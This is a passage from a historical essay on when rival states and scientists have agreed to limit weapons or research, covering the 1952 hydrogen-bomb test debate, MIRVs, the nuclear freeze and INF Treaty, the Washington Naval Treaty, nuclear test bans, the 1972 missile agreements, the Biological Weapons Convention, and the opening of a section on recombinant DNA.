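A mutual pledge would have required the least sacrifice in 1950, when neither government had a workable design. Calculations that year by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the existing approach to the bomb would fail, and the physicist Hans Bethe later wrote that the results would have led nearly every other scientist to give up. Teller and Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, and from then on the Americans had something to lose by stopping.

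The Soviet Union might have refused anyway. Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from building it, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong testimony against the unilateral promise that Oppenheimer and Conant wanted. It applies less directly to the proposal by Fermi and Rabi, which would have left the United States free to build the bomb if Stalin refused or cheated.

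### The proposal to postpone the first test

By early 1952 the American design was nearly ready for a full-scale test, code-named Mike. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War, believed that the test would end the last chance of keeping hydrogen bombs out of the world. That spring Acheson set up a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament to consider long-term arms control. Its members were Bush, Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, Dartmouth College president John Dickey, and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The young McGeorge Bundy was its secretary.

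The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record officials naming one condition after another for disarmament on 6 May. John Hickerson said that the United States should not demand a settlement of the main political disputes first, because people in the free world would not take its proposals seriously if it did. But he said that the fighting in Korea had to stop before disarmament. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, agreed that no inspection scheme could be put into effect without an armistice. He added that American forces would probably not be strong enough to deter a Soviet attack until after 1954.

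Johnson asked whether the United States could propose a "standstill" in armaments once that strength had made an attack on Europe unlikely. Bush answered that if such a time came, the two sides could settle their political quarrels as well. His answer anticipated Gray's paradox by forty years. Oppenheimer warned the meeting that time was not necessarily on America's side.

Bush then suggested a limit that could work without meeting any of these conditions. The United States would promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Each government could check the other from outside its borders, so Washington could tell whether Moscow kept its word without sending in inspectors. Bush offered this only as an illustration. John Ferguson, one of Nitze's colleagues, objected that it would remove the core of the American case, which was that disclosure and verification must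 have priority in any agreement. He worried that an easily verified pledge would weaken Washington's demand for inspection everywhere else, because people might conclude that inspection was not essential.

Over the summer the panel turned the illustration into a recommendation to postpone the test and seek a ban on all thermonuclear testing. Its members argued that nobody could develop the weapon without tests and that the United States would be safer if nobody had it. They were also concerned about the planned date, 1 November 1952, which was three days before a presidential election in which Truman was not a candidate. Bush said at a hearing in 1954 that it had been improper to "confront an incoming President with an accomplished test" for which that president would then be responsible. Bethe separately urged postponement in a September letter to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.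 The historian Alex Wellerstein published the letter in *Weekly Document Bethe Argues Against Mike Test 1952* (2012).

Officials responded with their own timetable. A memorandum of early September, printed in the diplomatic record with the State Department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), said that no major new approach to disarmament would be feasible until the end of the year, and that the panel's concern about timing "should of course be considered in that light". The test would take place two months before the end of the year. The memorandum also warned against letting disarmament be used for political advantage, and said the election and the panel's work were not necessarily connected.

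Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, was blunter, and at a meeting in October he wanted the idea put out of mind and any papers about it destroyed. Acheson had heard Bush's case in private and did not take it up. Bundy writes that Acheson judged the test had too much technical success and political support behind it to stop, and that this judgment was almost certainly right. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement.

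Historians differ about whether Truman wanted to delay it for any other reason. Bundy wrote that Truman took the suggestion to wait until after the election as a proposal to let politics interfere with national security. Galison and Bernstein report that Truman did try for a short delay, to keep the bomb out of the campaign, but gave up when advisers said that even a brief postponement would be too wasteful. The two accounts may be compatible, since Truman could have refused to order a political delay and still hoped for a technical one.

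Mike exploded on schedule with a force of about ten megatons, several hundred times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. On 16 November the government announced that it had been doing thermonuclear research, and justified further work by citing "the absence of effective and enforceable arrangements for the control of armaments" (State Department, 1952). By testing Mike two weeks earlier, it had ended the best chance of one such arrangement.

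The conditions that officials had named in May arrived late. The Korean armistice came on 27 July 1953, almost nine months after the Mike test. Sixteen days later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. In March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb that an aircraft could carry, and in November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb.

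These dates suggest that the United States could have waited without losing its lead. Mike weighed about 80 tons, too much for a weapon, and planners expected to need about 18 more months before they could stockpile anything based on it. The Soviet Union reached the same stage three years after Mike. If the Americans had waited six months for an answer from Moscow, and the Soviet timetable had stayed the same, the Americans would still have been about two and a half years ahead. Nobody in Washington knew this. In August 1952 Teller wrote that the Russians might well have advanced much further than the Americans.

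Going ahead may also have helped the Soviet programme. Bush and Oppenheimer had feared that Soviet scientists would learn a good deal from Mike's fallout. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this fear well founded, and reports that British scientists learned the key to hydrogen bomb design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But Sakharov recalled that his colleagues collected fresh snow after Mike to look for traces, and a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Even so, Soviet scientists knew from the size of the explosion that a much better design existed.

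A ban on thermonuclear tests would have had gaps. It would have allowed the pure fission bomb that the United States tested two weeks after Mike, which was forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments would also have had to argue about whether the ban covered the Soviet design of 1953, because it was no more powerful than that fission bomb and got only part of its yield from fusion. They would have needed to agree on something like a maximum yield, which was possible but less simple than Bush's pledge.

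The greater difficulty is Stalin, who had pursued the bomb without hesitation since 1945. Nothing from the Soviet side suggests that he would have agreed to stop in the autumn of 1952. He might have signed the pledge and continued to prepare, since he was not ready to test anyway. But he died on 5 March 1953, four months after Mike, so a postponement until the new president had settled in would have left the decision to his successors. Nobody could have planned on his death, and Beria was one of the successors, so this is a weak reason to think the ban would have succeeded, though it is a better reason to doubt that it was certain to fail.

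Bundy claimed little more than this. He called the proposal a case of "then or never", because a ban on hydrogen bombs could work only before anyone had one. Yet he did not say that Stalin would have accepted it, or even that a world without such weapons would have been better in every way. He was troubled that nobody had explored the idea. He had a personal interest in the matter as the panel's former secretary, though his essay credits Bush and leaves the panel out. His modest conclusion holds despite the evidence about Stalin, because the United States could have asked without losing much and gone ahead if the answer was no.

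### Missiles with several warheads

Sixteen years later the same question arose about a new kind of missile. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first flew such missiles in August 1968, when the Soviet Union had none. The official reason was that more warheads would overwhelm the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

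Critics worried about what would happen when both sides had missiles with multiple warheads. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and still faces 500 missiles. With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 667 missiles to destroy all 1,000 silos, and keeps 333 in reserve. Striking first now looks like a way to win, and each government knows the other can make the same calculation. The calculation ignores submarines, bombers and missiles that fail, so neither side could have counted on it, but it shows how a weapon that strengthens whichever side has it can leave both less safe.

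The time to limit MIRVs was before testing was finished. Each government could watch the other's missile flights, and neither would trust a MIRV it had not tested. Once testing was over, satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

In 1969 Senator Edward Brooke proposed a mutual halt to MIRV tests. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a broader resolution that asked President Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately suspend further deployment of strategic nuclear weapons. The resolution was not binding, and the first American missiles with MIRVs went into silos that June.

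In the same month as the vote, the two governments exchanged proposals at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Americans offered to ban MIRV testing and deployment, but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, and refused inspections. The American offer would have stopped Soviet engineers before their first test, after the Americans had already done many. The Soviet offer would have let those engineers catch up, and nobody could have verified the ban on production. Each government proposed limits that suited its own position, and neither tried hard to find a compromise.

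The 1972 agreement therefore limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, a difference American officials accepted partly because of MIRVs. The companion treaty on missile defence removed most of the original case for MIRVs, but by then the missiles existed and had other uses.

The American advantage did not last long. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s, on missiles large enough to carry more warheads than the American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". The two countries agreed in 1993 to remove MIRVs from land-based missiles, but that treaty never took effect.

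Restraint was probably more feasible here than in 1952. The two governments were already negotiating, each could monitor the other's flight tests, and the Senate favoured restraint. But Soviet leaders had just spent a decade working their way out of inferiority, and a test ban in 1970 would have left the United States with a partly proven weapon and the Soviet Union with none. A ban in the summer of 1968, before the first flight, would have been fairer to both. The SALT talks were about to start, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them by more than a year, while American testing continued.

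### The freeze and the INF Treaty

By 1980 many Americans believed that the large Soviet missiles, with their many warheads, could destroy American missiles in their silos. This fear shaped the reply to the next proposal, the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which the defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote in 1980. It asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. In June 1982 between half a million and a million people demonstrated in New York. That November voters approved freeze resolutions in eight of the nine states that held ballots on them, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a version by 278 votes to 149. The Senate turned it down in October.

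President Reagan opposed a nuclear freeze but did not reject arms control in principle. He said in March 1982 that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", so a freeze would preserve an American disadvantage. A year later he argued that a freeze "would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously in Geneva", where American diplomats were asking for deep reductions. In his view, the country had to rebuild its strength first, and could then get something better than a freeze.

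The argument was strongest in Europe. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe, and NATO had no equivalent on land. In December 1979 NATO announced it would deploy 572 American missiles from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this type. A freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and kept the American missiles out.

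For some time Reagan seemed to have been wrong. In July 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, who had earlier wanted to wait for Korea, privately worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both governments rejected it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. That autumn was among the tensest periods of the Cold War. In September a Soviet early-warning system had falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a malfunction.

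Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases, which Soviet governments had refused to allow since 1946. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that the two countries accepted inspections for these missiles before extending them to the long-range missiles that mattered more to them.

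This is the best case for waiting in the nuclear record. The delay produced a better agreement than the freeze or Nitze's compromise, which would have left some SS-20s in Europe. Gorbachev gave some support to the view that strength had worked. In his memoirs he called the decision to deploy the SS-20 an unforgivable adventure, and wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head", meaning the American missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes.

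The American missiles cannot be the whole explanation, because they arrived under Yuri Andropov, who responded by leaving the talks. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, made no deal either. Gorbachev faced the same missiles, but he wanted to spend less on weapons and more on a failing economy, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 gave him a vivid idea of what even a small nuclear war would do. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also restrict Reagan's missile defence programme, and the treaty followed within ten months. People who said in 1982 that strength must come first could not have known that such a leader would be in charge three years later.

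Supporters of the freeze explain the outcome differently. European governments had insisted on negotiations alongside the new missiles partly because so many of their citizens opposed the missiles. Some of the American officials who drafted the offer to scrap all such missiles expected Moscow to refuse it, and valued it as an answer to the demonstrators. When Gorbachev accepted, Washington could hardly withdraw the offer. Reagan's opinions mattered too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes Reagan and Gorbachev as willing partners for the disarmament movement, since each saw the elimination of nuclear weapons as a long-term goal. A president who wanted only superiority might have found a reason to wait longer.

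These explanations are more compatible than their supporters usually admit. Gorbachev would have had much less reason to give up the SS-20s without the American missiles, but the missiles would probably have stayed where they were under another Soviet leader. Public pressure helped produce an offer that both leaders could accept. Strength was therefore probably necessary for this treaty but not sufficient, since the treaty also depended on a change in Moscow that American policy did not control.

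NATO's delay also worked differently from the earlier ones. Its governments said in 1979 what they would deploy, when they would start and what would make them stop. In January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, Reagan said the United States was in its strongest position in years to build a working relationship with Moscow, and he then pursued one. The officials who put off Bush's proposal in 1952 also had conditions, but they let the test go ahead before any could be met.

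## When have rival states agreed to hold back?

American officials who postponed nuclear limits often had good reason to think the moment was poor, but rivals have sometimes agreed to hold back at moments that looked little better. Historians know a good deal about the months before four such agreements, on battleships, nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons. In each case it matters how well the rivals were getting on, whether they thought the weapon could decide a war, whether they could check on each other from outside their borders, and whether any of them stopped first.

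### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the summer of 1920, the United States, Britain and Japan, which had just won a war together, were starting to build warships against each other. The United States had a programme of sixteen battleships and battle cruisers under way, and Britain and Japan planned ships to match them. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and held that the country could reduce its armaments only after it joined the League of Nations. His objection was about timing, and its condition was clear but unlikely to be met, because the Senate had already refused to join. Warren Harding, who won the presidential election that November, opposed the League but still wanted the ships.

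Congress made the first move. Senator William Borah of Idaho had fought against joining the League of Nations and wanted to show that the United States could stay out without building up its arms. He proposed a resolution asking President Harding to invite Britain and Japan to a conference on cutting their naval programmes, and Congress passed it overwhelmingly. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, this forced Harding to act.

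Financial strain made the other governments willing to come. The British economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that in an arms race the Americans might demand harsh terms for repaying Britain's war debt. Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took almost a third of national spending. Its navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, had championed the new ships but now said of their cost, "I am at my wit's end." Voters also wanted cuts. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, note that the public in the victorious democracies saw the arms races before 1914 as a major cause of the war.

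The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. Some people had argued beforehand that the powers should settle their disputes in Asia before discussing ships, and others had argued the reverse. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, told the delegates he saw no sufficient reason for either delay and proposed working on both at once. In his speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he recalled that the peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had only asked governments to study the limitation of arms. He warned against both "plausible suggestions of postponement" and "impracticable counsels of perfection".

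Hughes then astonished the audience by listing the ships he wanted to scrap. The United States would give up thirty, totaling almost 850,000 tons by American Heritage's count. Fifteen were still under construction, and the government had already spent more than $330 million on those. Britain would scrap almost 600,000 tons and Japan about 450,000. For ten years, nobody would start building new capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships.

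The United States was still building, however, and would scrap nothing unless the others agreed. A refusal would also have been useful to Harding. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept, and thought they would be blamed for refusing. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that if they said no, the United States would join the race in earnest. It had the strongest economy and could best afford a race. Hughes was therefore offering to give up a lead that the United States did not yet have but probably had the money to build.

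The bargaining took twelve weeks. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and the Americans offered 60%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's messages, and NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) credits them with helping the negotiators hold Japan to the lowest figure it would accept. Katō took 60% in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Hughes readily agreed because he expected Congress to refuse the money for such bases anyway. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's scrap list, and in exchange the Americans finished two more ships and the British built two.

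The treaty in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Because technology might change, the powers would meet again after eight years to consider amendments.

No inspectors checked any of this. In a memorandum that Coe and Vaynman quote, the British Admiralty later wrote that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships and the size of their guns. Spies could not detect a ship that was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty thought small excesses hardly mattered. Hughes left naval aircraft out of his proposal because anyone could adapt commercial planes for war.

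The three navies were rivals but not enemies. Lloyd George said he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas, but he feared a contest that might one day lead to war. The admirals all regarded capital ships as the measure of naval power, and the head of the British navy had vowed to resign rather than surrender supremacy to the Americans. Lloyd George suspected that capital ships were obsolete, and several British newspapers said they were. Such doubts made it easier for politicians to overrule the admirals.

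The limits lasted almost fifteen years. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. By then the Japanese politicians who had valued it were losing power. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the savings as prime minister in 1922, was still resisting naval spending as finance minister when rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

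While the treaty lasted, it stopped the race in capital ships, but navies competed in other types of ship. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them. A conference in 1927 failed to limit the number of cruisers, and another in London succeeded in 1930. The treaty also let each navy turn two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan's conversions, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, in which carrier planes sank or damaged many of the battleships that the treaty had let the United States keep.

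### The test moratorium and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

The nuclear powers stopped testing, started again and then agreed on a narrower limit than the one they had abandoned. In 1957 President Eisenhower endorsed a test ban, but only if it came with international inspections and a halt to the production of bomb material, conditions Moscow was sure to refuse. Public fear of fallout was growing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. A 15-megaton American test in 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and one of the crew died.

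In the spring of 1958, a White House panel under Hans Bethe, the physicist who had wanted to postpone the Mike test, reported that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could verify a test ban well enough. It also expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year. Then, on 31 March, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the others did. This was less of a sacrifice than it sounded, since Soviet scientists had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. But *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the announcement put Washington under great political pressure.

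Eisenhower first asked whether anyone could detect cheating. Over the summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year while diplomats negotiated a permanent ban.

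Lewis Strauss, who had demanded the hydrogen bomb in 1949, thought this was a triumph for the Russians. Eisenhower objected that Strauss's side "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." All three countries hurried through their last tests in September and October, and the moratorium began on 31 October 1958. No country signed a treaty or admitted inspectors. Each government relied on its own instruments and on the others' fear of being the first to resume.

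A scientific error soon hindered the talks on a permanent ban. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to new data from their underground tests, the Geneva scientists had been too optimistic about telling small explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet delegates called this a diversion. The Air Force unit behind the new analysis had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, as Soviet scientists said at the time, but its work was so secret that a review did not find the mistake for several years. New evidence can justify delay, as the earlier discussion of option value showed, but here it was wrong, and secrecy kept outside scientists from correcting it.

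Even so, the two sides came close. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, and to observe a moratorium on those. They still had to settle, at a summit in Paris that May, how many inspections there would be each year and how long the moratorium would last. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. The summit collapsed, and the two sides lost their chance of a treaty. Nobody knows whether the leaders would otherwise have reached agreement, and negotiators had already failed for eighteen months to agree on inspections.

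The moratorium lasted another sixteen months. Khrushchev ended it on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his own military. Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, the most in any year, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. That December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban. The Americans had come down from twenty to eight or ten, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five.

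The dispute over these numbers mattered. The figure of twenty came from the idea of inspecting one in five of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred tremors a year. Suppose ten of the hundred were secret tests and inspectors chose their sites at random. Twenty inspections would then catch at least one test about 90% of the time, eight about 58% and three about 27%. Good intelligence about where to look would improve these odds. And a chance of detection well short of certainty might still deter a cheat, as Christian Herter argued when he was Eisenhower's acting secretary of state. He was willing to accept an "imperfect" system, while conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one.

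Khrushchev had another reason to resist. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", so the Soviet Union faced the transparency trade-off as the weaker side.

Kennedy broke the deadlock in a speech on 10 June 1963. He called for better relations and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but said for the first time that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

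The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because only those seemed to need inspectors. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, excluding underground tests removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin.

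It also removed most of the limit on weapons. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted superiority in every area of nuclear technology, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Testing continued underground for three decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban by ending the most visible and hated part of the arms race. Diplomats did not finish a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, gives the treaty some credit for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more. China still tested its first bomb in October 1964.

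The treaty was more successful at limiting fallout. The three original parties never tested above ground again, though France and China continued to do so for years. Burr and Montford cite an American government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

That benefit could have come sooner. Eisenhower proposed a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in September 1961. Khrushchev rejected both because he wanted a ban on all tests. Early in 1959, American officials had also resisted a partial ban, and John Foster Dulles, then secretary of state, called it politically impossible. The powers held out for a complete ban for four years, carried out the heaviest testing in history, and then accepted roughly what Eisenhower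 had offered. But the moratorium on all tests covered more than two of those years, and a partial ban in 1959 might have ended it early.

Relations were poor for most of this period. The moratorium lasted through a long quarrel over Berlin, and the treaty came nine months after the Cuban crisis, though by then both leaders wanted to reduce the tension. The American government never agreed on whether more tests would decide anything. The Joint Chiefs thought they would, while Bethe told Herter in 1958 that the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield". Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that the Soviet Union might cheat on a ban, but thought the United States would run a greater risk without one, because more countries would then get the bomb.

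### The missile agreements of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. An interim agreement, reached in the talks known as SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, restricted defences against such missiles.

Both sides had come to expect little gain from building more launchers. By 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based missiles, and each could destroy the other no matter who struck first. American leaders disagreed, however, about a race in missile defences. President Johnson and McNamara had thought it would be expensive and futile, but Nixon had promised voters superiority. In March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with interceptor missiles at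 a dozen sites. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually make such a system far better than anything the Soviet Union could build.

Congress nearly stopped Safeguard in August 1969, when the Senate split 50–50 over its first phase and the vice president cast the deciding vote. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that Laird and Packard then concluded they would not get twelve sites in the near future, while nothing would stop the Soviet Union from building as many as it liked. So they began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviets to roughly as many sites as Congress would fund. Officials who had always wanted a ban, because they thought defences made war more likely, readily agreed. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet delegation accepted the idea at once.

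The Pentagon soon regretted the offer. When senators seemed ready to fund defences for missile bases in the Midwest, Laird and Packard asked for a treaty that would give the United States four sites for every Soviet one. The American delegation spent much of 1971 arguing for this, and later for two to one. Laird and Packard then suggested surrounding American missile silos with thousands of small interceptors while leaving the Soviet Union with its single site near Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that Brezhnev would never sign an unequal treaty.

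A deadlock over offensive missiles had also held up the talks. It eased in May 1971, when the two governments announced that they would work out a treaty on defences together with some limits on offensive weapons. The final treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one.

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that this equality hid a continuing search for advantage. A complete ban on defences would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. The Pentagon preferred a treaty that let it keep testing, even though this made Soviet cheating harder to detect. It also insisted on a clause allowing either side to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, which the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. Laird's side saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology had improved and Congress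 was more receptive. In effect, they reversed the timing objection by accepting a limit because the time was not right for building.

Maurer finds the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, but sees some reason to think that Soviet leaders were also seeking a margin of superiority. His reading of the American side rests on internal records and is convincing. It does not mean the treaty was a trick, because Nixon's government also contained officials who sincerely wanted stability, and the deal needed both groups.

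Baker notes that under these agreements each government watched the other with satellites, and presumably with spies. Neither side admitted inspectors, but both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Missile defences suited this kind of checking because they depended on huge radars that took years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied any breach for six years before admitting it.

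Relations in 1972 were improving but still tense. Less than three weeks before the summit, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used, and many of his advisers expected Brezhnev to cancel. Neither government had stopped building weapons before there was an agreement to sign, although the US Senate had come close to imposing a limit on the American side.

The freeze on launchers was due to expire in 1977, but both governments kept observing it for some years afterward. It did not limit warheads, which multiplied with the spread of missiles that carried several each (MIRVs). The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States left it in June 2002 under the withdrawal clause that the Pentagon had demanded.

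### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, eight days after the SALT talks opened in Helsinki, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whether or not anyone else did. It would never use them, would destroy its stocks, and would limit its research to defences such as vaccines.

Two years earlier the American biological weapons programme had looked secure. Its troubles began with chemical weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was already attracting criticism. Members of Congress started to ask about chemical and biological weapons together. That summer Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons first, since armies relied on them less. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both kinds or neither. In the spring of 1969 Laird asked for a review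 of American policy, and Nixon ordered one in May.

Many of the reviewers concluded that germs could do very little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to keep the option. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued for giving it up because such weapons might become powerful and cheap, and a country with a large nuclear arsenal had the most to lose if poorer countries could threaten whole cities. The United States therefore had no interest in showing others how to make them. On this view, a country's lead in a technology is a reason to stop early, before its work makes the weapon easier for others to build.

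The renunciation did not depend on any Soviet promise. Nixon extended it to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970, and the Americans had destroyed their stocks by 1973. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand to deal with chemical weapons at the same time, and in April 1972 governments began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons and came into force in 1975. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

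Nobody could check compliance from outside. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and they fit inside a building that looks ordinary from a satellite. American officials knew this but accepted a convention without inspections because the United States had already given up biological weapons and could answer a biological attack with nuclear ones. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, they assumed that a state would gain too little from cheating to be tempted.

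Soviet leaders created Biopreparat soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which their government had agreed to oversee as one of its three depositaries. The organisation claimed to develop civilian medicines. Behind this cover and in military laboratories, tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but Meselson, who examined the evidence in the 1980s, found the official story plausible. He did not establish that the anthrax had come from the plant until he was able to lead a team to the city in the 1990s. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. President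 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

This is the clearest failure among the four agreements, but it is less clear whether the American decision contributed to it. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and might well have expanded the work anyway. Nixon's example did not persuade the people who ran the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their own programme better. Inspections might therefore have helped, both by exposing Soviet cheating and by showing that the Americans were not cheating.

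The United States seems to have lost little by stopping. Its nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack, and it avoided the accidents and expense of a programme it did not need. The convention remains in force but has no inspectors. Governments negotiated a system of inspections for more than six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that visits would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories.

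## When have scientists and industries held back?

Researchers and companies have sometimes stopped work they could have continued, occasionally before any government told them to. They relied mostly on funders who could withhold money and colleagues who would notice a breach, since they had no satellites to monitor one another. The four cases covered here are gene splicing, ozone-depleting chemicals, dangerous pathogens and mirror-image bacteria. They differ in how much people knew about the danger when the limits began and how much people stood to lose by accepting them.

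### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was learning to join DNA from different organisms. Some of the DNA came from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in the laboratory and that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

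By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another, to put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Other scientists began to ask for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

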